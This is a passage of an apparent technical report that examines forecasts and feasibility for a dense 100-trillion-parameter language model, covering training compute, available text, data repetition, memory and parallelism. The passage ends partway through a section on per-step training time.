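A stricter version with the same deadline, Metaculus' *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023), opened ten months later, in January 2023. It drew much less attention. At one point 35 forecasters gave a combined probability of 28 percent, with a range of 20 to 33 percent. In late 2025 the probability was 15 percent, according to a panel beside Barnett's question.

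No dense model with 100 trillion parameters was publicly known when the stricter question closed on 1 January 2026. A forecast of 28 percent could still have been reasonable, because events with that probability usually don't happen. The 15 percent forecast in late 2025 is harder to defend, because with only a few weeks left, a developer would have had to have already trained a dense model 185 times the size of PaLM in secret. Many participants had probably made a forecast years earlier and never updated it.

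The early "yes" on the older question also doesn't show that the trend in dense models held. Around that time, two systems were claimed to have 100 trillion parameters, but neither was a larger version of GPT-3.

### What Persia and BaGuaLu did

Persia is software for training recommender systems. Researchers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou and their colleagues described it in November 2021, and said it could handle models of up to 100 trillion parameters. They noted that embedding tables could make up more than 99.99 percent of such a model. At that share, the neural network behind the tables has at most 10 billion parameters, fewer than Turing-NLG. Nearly all the 100 trillion parameters therefore need storage but almost no arithmetic. Persia solved a problem in managing that storage, but it is almost no evidence that anyone could train a dense model with as many parameters.

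BaGuaLu was closer to a language model. Its developers built it to train mixture-of-experts transformers on the New Generation Sunway, a Chinese supercomputer, using more than 37 million processor cores. Ma, He and colleagues presented it in *BAGUALU* at a conference on 5 April 2022, eight days after Barnett's question resolved.

Their results cover three sizes, with different evidence for each:

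| Total parameters | What the developers showed |
|---|---|
| 1.93 trillion | they trained a model in an initial test |
| 14.5 trillion | the system could train at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| 174 trillion | the system had the "capability" to train a model this large |

The Decoder reports that the 1.93-trillion-parameter model outperformed Google's Switch Transformer in the initial test. This is the only one of the three results about how well a model worked. The 14.5-trillion-parameter result is a measurement of speed, which requires only a short run. The claim about 174 trillion parameters is that the machine can hold the model and carry out steps of its training.

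The South China Morning Post gave a different impression, reporting that the team had trained a model with 174 trillion parameters and describing it as being as sophisticated as a human brain. The comparison again relied on the number of synapses, which Ma and colleagues had mentioned themselves, but nothing in their results supports a comparison of abilities.

If the 174 trillion parameters had been dense, and the team had trained the model on 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, the usual estimate of the compute needed would be 6 × 174 trillion × 300 billion, or 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the speed of the run with 14.5 trillion parameters, training would have taken about ten years on the whole supercomputer. A mixture of experts needs less compute, depending on how many experts handle each token, but training it fully would still have taken far longer than a demonstration.

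Both systems could adjust 100 trillion parameters in response to data, which is training in the literal sense. But most people who read about GPT-4 and 100 trillion parameters had in mind a finished model that answers questions better than its predecessors. Nobody has shown such a model at that size, dense or sparse.

### Forecasts since 2024

By the end of 2024, forecasters were discussing whether models would return to their earlier size, let alone reach 100 trillion parameters. Erdil expected the next generation, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, in the first half of 2025. He thought these models would probably match or slightly exceed GPT-4's size, and gave an 80 percent chance that most of them would have more parameters.

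Erdil's forecast remains unresolved because the companies have not published their models' sizes. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, slightly later than he expected. Li's revised estimates for later models put GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, more than the 1.8 trillion that Erdil assumed for GPT-4, and Claude Opus 4.7 below 1.8 trillion, though its refusals may have lowered its estimate. The forecast was about most models of that generation, so a good estimate for one of them would not settle it.

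He also gave a 60 percent chance that the largest leading models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation, a period that ends around 2028. There is some evidence on each side. The largest open model grew 2.7-fold in total parameters between July 2025 and July 2026, and at that pace it would grow about 20-fold in three years. But that is only one year of data, and open models probably started smaller than the leading closed ones. The 10-trillion-parameter model that Musk says xAI is training would be less than six times as large as GPT-4.

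Even tenfold growth would leave these models well short of 100 trillion. If the 2025 generation had between 1.8 and 4.7 trillion total parameters, the largest models of 2028 would have between 18 and 47 trillion. Reaching 100 trillion by that date would take 21-fold to 56-fold growth.

Metaculus' *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model trained* (2020) is a forecasting question about the largest model of any kind trained before 2030. In late 2025, the combined forecast of 51 people was 1.01 quadrillion parameters, ten times the old target of 100 trillion, with a range from 190 trillion to 7 quadrillion.

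The question does not require the model to be dense, process language or work well, so the largest model that counts may already be BaGuaLu, with 174 trillion parameters. Growing from there to 1.01 quadrillion would take only 2.5 doublings, or one about every three years from 2022 to 2030. That is close to the slow pace that Villalobos and colleagues found for the decades before 2018. The low end of the range is barely above BaGuaLu's size. A forecaster could therefore expect some model to reach a quadrillion parameters by 2030 and still think a dense language model with 100 trillion very unlikely.

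## How much computation and text would training it take?

Training a dense model with 100 trillion parameters could take from about 2 × 10²⁶ to more than 10³⁰ FLOP, depending on how much text the developer uses. The low end is less than the largest known training run used. The high end is thousands of times more than that run used, and would probably require more good text than the public web contains.

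### Five amounts of training text

Training a dense model of this size takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per token, by the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D. The total depends on how many tokens the developer chooses to train on. The cases below cover the range of plausible choices, and the last column compares each total with the training computation for xAI's Grok 4, which was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI.

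| Case | Basis for the amount of text | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | same as GPT-3 | 300 billion | 0.003 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 0.36 |
| B | Kaplan's law, extended from GPT-3 | 3.1 trillion | 0.03 | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 |
| C | similar to recent open models | 30 trillion | 0.3 | 1.8 × 10²⁸ | 36 |
| D | all usable public text | 300 trillion | 3 | 1.8 × 10²⁹ | 360 |
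| E | 20 tokens per parameter | 2 quadrillion | 20 | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 2,400 |

Gopher and MT-NLG used about as much text as GPT-3, so a forecaster who expected only the parameter count to grow would have assumed roughly case A.

Case B follows Kaplan's scaling law, which developers trusted at the time. A model with 100 trillion parameters is 571 times as large as GPT-3. Under this law, training text grows as model size to the power 0.27 / 0.73, or 0.37, and 571^0.37 is about 10.5. The model would train on 10.5 times GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, or 3.1 trillion. Kaplan and colleagues found that large models learn more from each token, so they favoured training a very large model on fairly little text and stopping well before its loss levels off. But they expected their laws to stop holding at around a trillion parameters, a hundredth of this model's size.

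For case C, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. In 2025, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion. Closed models may have used more. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, though it wasn't clearly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

Nobody knows how well a model would work in cases A, B and C, because all three have less text per parameter than the well-known dense models. PaLM trained on 1.44 tokens per parameter, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), and MT-NLG on about 0.5. Hoffmann's experiments included a few small models with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling* reports that some of these had losses up to 70 percent higher than other models trained with similar compute. The usual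 formula for loss fits them so badly that the paper's main analysis leaves out the five worst.

### Comparison with the largest known training runs

Case A would take about a third of Grok 4's compute. So by 2025, at least one company could have done the computation to train a dense model with 100 trillion parameters, if it had used no more text than GPT-3 was trained on.

That amount of compute is also becoming common. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took over 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If current trends continue, there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

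It is harder to say how far away case B is. In July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, but developers often keep their training compute secret, so larger runs may well have happened since. If compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, as in Epoch AI's trend, the largest run would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2026, twice case B. Informal guesses for the newest models are lower, at a little over 10²⁷ FLOP. Even that amount seemed uncertain not long ago. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a forecasting question about whether any developer will reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027.

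Cases C, D and E far exceed all of these figures. Case C would take nearly five times the compute that the fivefold trend gives for October 2026, and case E more than 300 times.

### Why 20 tokens per parameter is uncertain

The ratio in case E comes from Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues extrapolated their results to models of up to 10 trillion parameters, the largest of which would need 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Extending the trend to 100 trillion parameters gives about 2.2 quadrillion tokens and 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, slightly more than case E.

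These projections came from the first of their three methods. Their third method, the formula L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β, gives a very different answer. For a model of size N, the best amount of text D satisfies

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

With Hoffmann's constants, a model with 100 trillion parameters should train on about 260 tokens per parameter, or 26 quadrillion tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* fitted its constants to 240 of Hoffmann's data points, and they give only 13 tokens per parameter.

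The gap is so large because small differences in α and β matter a lot over a long extrapolation. In the formula, the best amount of text grows as N^(α/β). Hoffmann's α/β is 1.19, so text must grow faster than model size, and the ratio rises from about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla to 260 at 100 trillion parameters. The corrected α/β is 0.95, so the ratio falls slightly from about 20 over the same range.

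The figure of 260 is almost certainly wrong. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the program fitting their formula had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over all data points instead of adding them up. The early stop also explains the narrow range they reported for one exponent, from 0.454 to 0.455. A range that narrow would have required around 600,000 training runs, and they had fewer than 500.

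The corrected figure also has a wide margin of error. The exponent for optimal size, 0.513, has a standard error of about 0.018. Even if the ratio for a 70-billion-parameter model were known exactly, an error of that size would change the ratio for 100 trillion parameters by a factor of about 1.6.

Meta's experiments for Llama 3 pointed to a higher ratio, about 40 tokens per parameter for a training run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The ratio rose by about 15 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, so extrapolating to 100 trillion parameters gives about 80 tokens per parameter.

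| Source of the ratio | Tokens per parameter | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected formula | 13 | 1.3 quadrillion | 7.7 × 10²⁹ |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, first method | 22 | 2.2 quadrillion | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Llama 3 experiments | about 80 | 8 quadrillion | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, published formula | 260 | 26 quadrillion | 1.6 × 10³¹ |

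Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the quality of the training text. *Chinchilla Scaling* cites work by Bi and colleagues, who found that the best ratio of text to parameters is lower when the text is of higher quality. If so, no single ratio applies to all developers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports Hoffmann's guidance overall, but that guidance is based on models with at most about 16 billion parameters. A model with 100 trillion would be more than 6,000 times larger.

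The best ratio is perhaps somewhere between 10 and 80 tokens per parameter, which puts case E towards the lower end. Training at a different ratio wastes compute, but the loss is limited. PaLM had less than a tenth of the text per parameter that Hoffmann's results call for. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that at PaLM's scale, switching from Kaplan's way of dividing compute to Hoffmann's was worth about a fourfold increase in compute.

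### How much public text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, updated 2024) estimated the supply of text in *Will we run out of data?*, starting from the number of pages in Google's index. They put that number at about 250 billion, with a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. When Villalobos and colleagues simulated the full range of each number, the median was 510 trillion tokens and the interval ran from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

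They also used the user statistics of large online platforms to estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. Adding up the years gives about 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web. This total includes private pages that search engines can't reach, so it is an upper limit for the indexed web.

Much of this text is useless for training. In one study that Villalobos and colleagues cite, a model did best when trained on only about a tenth of the raw web data. Another team built a good dataset while discarding much less. Villalobos and colleagues conclude that developers can use 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text without clearly harming the model.

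Developers can also train on the same text more than once, which Villalobos and colleagues treat as multiplying the supply by two to five. Using middle values for both adjustments gives 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3, or about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, where Villalobos worked, gives the same figure for the effective stock, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Case C would use a tenth of this stock, and case D would use all of it. Case E would need nearly seven times the central estimate and twice the top of the range. The estimate already includes repetition, so repeating the text further would add little.

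The supply of text is also growing slowly. Villalobos and colleagues assume it grows 0 to 10 percent a year, while the largest training datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. They projected that developers would probably use up the supply between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, or a year or two earlier if they overtrain their models. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) likewise describes web text as growing roughly linearly while compute grows exponentially.

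At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters. The model in case D is almost seven times larger, so it would be what Epoch AI calls undertrained. Making a model larger without adding text still lowers the loss, but by less and less. Epoch AI calculates from Hoffmann's formula that, with 300 trillion tokens, the gains level off at about what a hundredfold increase in compute would achieve if model size and text grew in balance.

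### What repetition adds

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiments on repeated text, reported in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens in total. The training runs ranged from one epoch, which is one complete pass through the text, to 1,500 epochs.

Repeating text for a few epochs was nearly as good as training on new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens. Further repetition helped less and less, and by about 16 epochs it added little.

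Muennighoff and colleagues describe this with a formula for the effective amount of text, D′:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant that they estimate at about 15. With that value, the formula gives:

| Epochs | Worth this many times the original text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
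| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| unlimited | 16 |

Repetition can make text worth at most 16 times its original amount, so the 2 quadrillion effective tokens in case E require at least 125 trillion unique tokens. If Villalobos and colleagues are right that 10 to 40 percent of the indexed web is usable, it holds between about 50 and 200 trillion usable tokens. No amount of repetition would be enough with 100 trillion. With 200 trillion, about 15 epochs would be enough, but the model would process 2.9 quadrillion tokens in all, and training it would take 1.8 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 50 percent more than case E.

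The formula assumes that the developer repeats the whole dataset evenly. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which repeating 0.1 percent of the data 100 times made a model significantly worse.

They also found that extra parameters lose their value faster than repeated text. In one test with 25 billion different tokens and a budget of 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a model 27 percent smaller than Hoffmann's law suggests, trained for more epochs, reached a lower loss than a model of the suggested size. This counts against a very large model when text is scarce and compute is limited.

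With almost unlimited compute, however, a very large model could make sense. For a dataset of 100 million tokens, the best model trained for a single epoch had about 7 million parameters. The lowest loss came from models with 20 to 60 times as many parameters, trained for 20 to 60 epochs with around 7,000 times the compute. For 100 trillion different tokens, the best model for one epoch would have about 5 trillion parameters. If the same multiples held, the lowest loss would come from a model with 100 to 300 trillion parameters, and training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, or 17 times as much as case E. This extrapolates from a dataset a millionth of the size, so it shows only that scarce text does not by itself rule out an enormous model.

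A different kind of language model might get more out of the same text. GPT-3 and most of its successors predict the tokens of a text in order. A diffusion language model instead learns to restore tokens that the training program has hidden at random. Each epoch hides different tokens, so the model has something new to predict even in text it has already seen. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) applies Muennighoff's formula to both kinds and finds that diffusion models do better when text is limited. In the formula, this advantage would appear as a higher R*. With 100 trillion different tokens, R* would have to be at least 19 for case E to be possible. No one knows whether the advantage would last in models with trillions of parameters.

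### Code, images, video and private text

Muennighoff and colleagues replaced part of the training text with Python code. Models with 4.2 billion parameters did just as well on 19 language tasks when code made up half of their 84 billion training tokens. Adding code could therefore double the supply, and four epochs of the mixture would be equivalent to about eight times the original text. There isn't enough code to do this in case D or E. The collection they used has 3 terabytes, which is less than a trillion tokens at 4 bytes each.

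Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web also has 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, counting an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens. Together with 510 trillion tokens of indexed text, that makes about 2.2 quadrillion, slightly more than case E needs. But these are raw amounts, and the useful share is probably much smaller. Models such as GPT-4V have trained on images and text together, and one study found that several kinds of data can reinforce each other, but it is not clear how much a model learns about language from a second of video.

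Private text could add even more. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. Using private messages would seriously violate privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. The text is also likely to be lower in quality than ordinary web pages, and rival companies control different parts of it. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that even using all of it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half.

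Paying people to write the text would be impractical. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. They would need more than 20 years to write enough for case E.

### Synthetic text

Language models can write much faster. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 50 trillion tokens a year. At that rate, generating the text for case E would take around 40 years, but a developer could finish sooner by using more chips.

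Generating all the training text with a dense model of one trillion parameters would add only a third of a percent to the training compute. Generating a token takes 2 × 10¹² FLOP, while training the 100-trillion-parameter model on it takes 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the developer kept only the best tenth of the generated text, generation would add about 3 percent.

It is harder to generate text that teaches the larger model something new. Villalobos and colleagues describe the evidence up to 2024 as mixed. When researchers repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier models, their text became more uniform and less realistic, but mixing in human text or making the generated text more varied reduced the damage.

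Synthetic data worked best where a program could check the result, such as whether a proof is valid. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and its AlphaGeometry learned from computer-generated attempts at geometry problems. Most writing can't be checked this way. A program can't easily check whether a generated history of a small town is true, for example, and the largest models would need a great deal of such text.

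## What hardware could hold and train the model?

Memory is no longer the main obstacle to a dense model with 100 trillion parameters. Its weights and the other values stored during training would take up about 1.6 petabytes (1,600 terabytes), which would fit in 116 Nvidia racks or a single large cluster of Google's chips. Training the model in months instead of centuries is harder, because enormous numbers of chips have to exchange results at every step, and some of the work can't start until earlier work has finished.

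### The model's shape

The formula N ≈ 12 × layers × width² allows many shapes. GPT-3's width is 128 times its number of layers. For a model with the same proportions,

12 × layers × (128 × layers)² = 100 trillion

which gives about 800 layers and a width of 102,000. A single layer would have 125 billion parameters, over 70 percent as many as the whole of GPT-3.

These proportions may not be the best ones. Isaev, McDonald and Vuduc, in *Scaling Infrastructure to Support Multi-Trillion Parameter LLM Training*, point out that one analysis supports a constant ratio of 128, while another supports a ratio that rises exponentially with the number of layers. Both analyses used models at least a hundred times smaller than the leading ones of 2023.

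Other plans for models of this size have fewer, wider layers. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) found that the number of layers in the models from Hoffmann's experiments grew roughly as the parameter count to the power 0.27. Gherghescu and colleagues chose a shape for a model with about 100 trillion parameters, as did Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues (2021) in *ZeRO-Infinity*.

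| Basis | Layers | Width | Parameters per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's proportions | 800 | 102,000 | 125 billion |
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's rule | 530 | 125,000 | 190 billion |
| Rajbhandari and colleagues | 315 | 164,000 | 322 billion |
| Gherghescu and colleagues | 134 | 244,000 | 716 billion |

The choice between more layers and wider layers affects how fast the model can train, because a token has to pass through the layers one after another, while many chips can work on a wide layer at once.

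### How much memory training takes

At 2 bytes each, the weights alone take up 200 terabytes. Training needs several times as much memory. Developers usually train in mixed precision, where the chips multiply 16-bit numbers for speed but keep a 32-bit copy of every weight. They need the copy because many weight changes are too small to register in 16 bits. Adam, the usual method for turning gradients into weight changes, also keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square.

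Together these come to 16 bytes per parameter. Rajbhandari and colleagues count 20, because they also store a 32-bit copy of the gradients. Gherghescu and colleagues need only 4, because they use 4-bit and 8-bit numbers throughout.

| Bytes per parameter | Common mixed precision | Rajbhandari and colleagues | Gherghescu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights used in multiplication | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
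| Gradients | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| More precise copy of the weights | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Adam's running averages | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| More precise copy of the gradients | none | 4 | none |
| Total | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Total for 100 trillion parameters | 1.6 petabytes | 2 petabytes | 0.4 petabytes |

The lowest figure is the least certain because Gherghescu and colleagues, who were studying networks, did not test whether a model trained with such low-precision numbers would learn as well as one trained with higher precision.

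Training also requires memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass reuses. The 315-layer model would need about 3 gigabytes per token, based on figures from Rajbhandari and colleagues. Training programs commonly save only the input to each layer and recompute the rest during the backward pass. This cuts the memory to about 100 megabytes per token but adds a third to the computation.

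Leaving activations aside, this is how much hardware it takes to hold the model:

| Hardware | Memory | Needed for the weights | Needed for training, at 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 GPU | 80 gigabytes | 2,500 | 20,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 GPU | 192 gigabytes | 1,042 | 8,334 |
| Rack of 72 GB200 GPUs | 13.8 terabytes | 15 | 116 |
| Google Ironwood pod of 9,216 TPUs | 1.77 petabytes | a ninth of one | 1 |

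Nvidia's newer GPUs have up to 288 gigabytes of memory each, which would reduce the number of racks needed from 116 to 78. Very fast links connect the GPUs in a rack and the TPUs in a pod, so a developer could already buy or rent one tightly linked system that holds the whole training state.

That system would still be far too slow to train the model. Gherghescu and colleagues give the peak speed of a GB200 rack as 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers. Even if 116 racks ran at that speed without interruption, training would take about 455 years on 20 tokens per parameter (case E in the previous section) and 68 years on all usable public text (case D).

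### Splitting the work between chips

At 16 bytes per parameter, one layer of the 800-layer model needs 2 terabytes of memory, more than ten GB200 GPUs can hold. A developer therefore has to split each layer across several GPUs, and in practice combines this with other ways of dividing the work.

Data parallelism uses several copies of the model, each processing a different part of the batch, which is the set of tokens used for one update to the weights. At the end of each step, the copies add up their gradients so that they all make the same update. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, this requires each copy to receive almost two numbers per parameter. For 100 trillion parameters and 2-byte numbers, that is almost 400 terabytes per copy in every step. The amount does not depend on the number of tokens, so a larger batch allows more computation for the same data transfer. Data parallelism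 reaches its limit when the batch is too small to divide among more copies.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within each layer. Every chip multiplies by its own piece and gets only part of each sum, so the chips have to combine their results before the next operation can begin. In a large cluster, each chip receives about

8 × layers × batch × √(width × feed-forward width / chips)

numbers per step, where "chips" is the number that share each layer. Using four times as many chips halves the data each one receives but cuts its arithmetic to a quarter, so communication takes up a growing share of the time. It also happens several times in every layer, which makes the fast links within a rack almost essential.

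The pieces also mustn't get too small. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions with 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that square matrices need to be about 900 numbers wide to keep it busy. In simulations by Isaev and colleagues, a model with one trillion parameters stopped gaining speed at around 12,000 GPUs, partly because the pieces became too small. The largest matrices in the 800-layer model measure 102,000 by 409,000, so they can be split into many more pieces before reaching that point.

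Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different groups of chips, called stages, which work like an assembly line. Each stage only has to send its output to the next, so there is little data to move. The difficulty is that later stages have nothing to do until the first results arrive, and earlier ones run out of work at the end of the forward pass. Developers reduce this waiting by cutting the batch into smaller chunks. With S stages and m chunks, the simplest schedule leaves the chips idle for this share of the time:

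(S − 1) / (S − 1 + m)

With 800 stages and 800 chunks, the chips would be idle half the time. Reducing this to 10 percent would take about 7,200 chunks. A newer schedule has no idle time if S stages are given at least 2S − 1 chunks, or 1,599 here, but it needs roughly twice the memory. Splitting a batch of 4 million tokens into 1,599 chunks would leave about 2,500 tokens in each, or only 250 if data parallelism also divided the batch among ten copies of the model.

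Sharding reduces the memory that data parallelism wastes. Every copy of the model would normally store the same 12 bytes of optimizer state for each parameter, including the high-precision weights. ZeRO, developed at Microsoft, divides this state among the copies. With ten copies, each would need about half a petabyte, or 5.2 bytes per parameter instead of 16. This takes no extra communication, because each copy can collect the summed gradients for its share, update those weights, and send the results to the others.

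ZeRO can also shard the gradients and then the weights. Sharding the weights requires more communication, because each GPU has to collect a layer's weights just before using them. If a developer relied on this method alone, every GPU would have to receive all 200 terabytes of weights in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. A GB200's connection to other racks carries 100 gigabytes per second, so these transfers would take more than an hour per step.

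Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that as a cluster grows, it is best to increase all the kinds of splitting together. In their simplest calculation for a dense model, a cluster with 16 times as many chips should split each layer four times as finely and use twice as many stages and twice as many copies. Meta combined the methods in a similar way to train Llama 3.1 405B. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it usually kept tensor parallelism within single servers and used the slower network between them for data parallelism, which can tolerate delays. The GPUs achieved 38 to 43 percent of their peak speed, a share known as utilisation.

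### A design with 1.67 million GPUs

Gherghescu and colleagues worked out how their 134-layer dense model could run on 1.67 million GB200 GPUs, divided between two sites on opposite coasts of the United States. They assign 18 GPUs to each layer, so one copy of the model takes 2,412 GPUs, and there are 696 copies. The forward pass through one layer takes 133 milliseconds and the backward pass twice as long. Communication adds the following:

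| Method | Data moved in one layer | Time | Overlaps with arithmetic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism, 18 GPUs per layer | 7.8 gigabytes per pass | 8.2 milliseconds | no |
| Pipeline parallelism, 134 stages | 217 megabytes per GPU and pass | 2.2 milliseconds | no |
| Data parallelism, 696 copies | 358 gigabytes of gradients | 98 milliseconds for the slowest stage within a site | yes |

The GPUs would spend about 5 percent of their time waiting for data. If the links within a rack were as slow as those between racks, the GPUs would wait more than 40 percent of the time.

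A standard network design would need 87,500 switches and 2.4 million links at each site, though a more efficient layout could use 39,000 switching chips and 800,000 cables. Existing network software would also slow data transfers. In a simulation with 8,192 machines, transfers between pipeline stages took 9 milliseconds instead of the ideal 1, because many collided on the same routes. Spreading each transfer over all available routes brought the time within 5 percent of the ideal.

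Gherghescu and colleagues conclude that training such a model is technically possible, but they only consider the part of each step when every GPU is busy. To reach that state, each copy of the model needs at least 267 chunks to fill its 134 stages, even with the schedule that has no idle time. They make each chunk a sequence of 32,000 tokens, so a single step across 696 copies would need about 6 billion tokens, roughly 370 times the largest batch used for Llama 3.1 405B.

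### Keeping the model in slower memory

A developer with fewer GPUs could keep most of the model in cheaper memory and load each layer when the GPUs need it. Isaev and colleagues explain in a poster that this adds no time if the system loads the next layer and moves out the previous one while the GPU is still computing the current one.

They tested the idea with Calculon, a program that estimates how long training would take. It evaluates a combination of model, hardware and splitting method in about a millisecond, so they could search billions of combinations. The best combination for a model with 128 trillion parameters reached a utilisation of more than 75 percent on 4,096 GPUs. Each GPU had about 120 gigabytes of fast memory, 50 percent more than an H100, and about 2 terabytes of slower memory. For models of around 100 trillion parameters, they estimate that about one terabyte of slower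 memory per GPU can be enough if data moves to and from it at 100 gigabytes per second in each direction.

These results are simulated, and the predicted utilisation is nearly twice what Meta achieved with a model less than a hundredth the size. Even if that utilisation were realistic, 4,096 GPUs as fast as the H100 would take about two years to train a model with 100 trillion parameters on the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3, and about 12,500 years to train it on 20 tokens per parameter.

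Rajbhandari and colleagues at Microsoft built ZeRO-Infinity, a working system that moves sharded weights, gradients and optimizer state to ordinary computer memory or solid-state drives. They calculated that the drives in 96 Nvidia servers, which have 1,536 GPUs in total, could hold a model with 100 trillion parameters.

The drives are slow, so the system divides each parameter matrix among all the GPUs, and every GPU loads its part at the same time. With data moving at a given bandwidth, the efficiency is

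(tokens per GPU × bandwidth) / (tokens per GPU × bandwidth + GPU speed)

The V100 GPUs tested could each do 70 trillion FLOP per second. If each one processes a single sequence of 1,024 tokens per step, it is about 50 percent efficient with a bandwidth of 70 gigabytes per second. A GPU that is ten times faster needs ten times the bandwidth, or ten times as many tokens per step, to be equally efficient.

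In tests on 512 V100s, the largest model that ZeRO-Infinity could run had 32 trillion parameters. Rajbhandari and colleagues report speeds for models of up to 20 trillion parameters. Each GPU performed 43 trillion FLOP per second when the model had 10 trillion parameters, but only 34 trillion FLOP per second when it had 20 trillion parameters, because there was too little ordinary memory to hold the activations of a larger batch.

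Rajbhandari and colleagues' 100-trillion figure is therefore a claim about how large a model the hardware can hold, like BaGuaLu's 174 trillion. If the 1,536 GPUs ran a 100-trillion-parameter model at the speed measured for 20 trillion parameters, training it on as much text as was used for GPT-3 would take more than a century. Rajbhandari and colleagues concede that training in a reasonable time "still requires massive leaps in compute".

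Using slower memory noticeably slows training, at least on small clusters. *TRANSIT* (2026) reports that existing methods for using it cut the speed of each GPU by up to about 38 percent when a 70-billion-parameter model had to train on 16 H100s instead of 24. *MLP-Offload* (2025) notes that using drives causes a smaller relative slowdown when training spans many servers, because communication between servers already takes up much of the time. A very large cluster would also have less need for slower memory, since a million GB200 GPUs have about 120 times the fast memory that the model requires.

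### How large a batch can be

Most of the methods above work better with a larger batch, but a larger batch doesn't always teach the model more. The gradient from a few tokens is a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to change the weights. More tokens make it more precise, until the remaining noise hardly matters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from earlier work for the improvement from one step:

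improvement = largest possible improvement / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

The noise scale, measured in tokens, is also called the critical batch size. A batch of that size gives half the largest improvement possible in one training step. A batch ten times as large gives 91 percent, so ten times the computation achieves less than twice the improvement.

The critical batch size rises as the model improves. Meta started training Llama 3.1 405B with 4 million tokens per batch and later increased this to 8 million and then 16 million. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect the critical size to grow as training compute to the power 1/6, but DeepSeek researchers measured a power of 0.33. Case E would use about 33,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, so starting from 16 million tokens, the first rule gives a batch of about 90 million tokens and the second about 500 million.

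The design by Gherghescu and colleagues would need 6 billion tokens, which is 12 times the higher estimate. By the formula, the model would need about 13 times as much text to make the same progress as with small batches. Case E already needs more text than the public web can probably supply. Shorter sequences would reduce the problem, and so would fewer copies of the model with more GPUs in each.

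### The time each step takes

Adding chips also cannot shorten training below a minimum duration, because each step must finish before the next one starts. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model, each layer takes two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one after the other.

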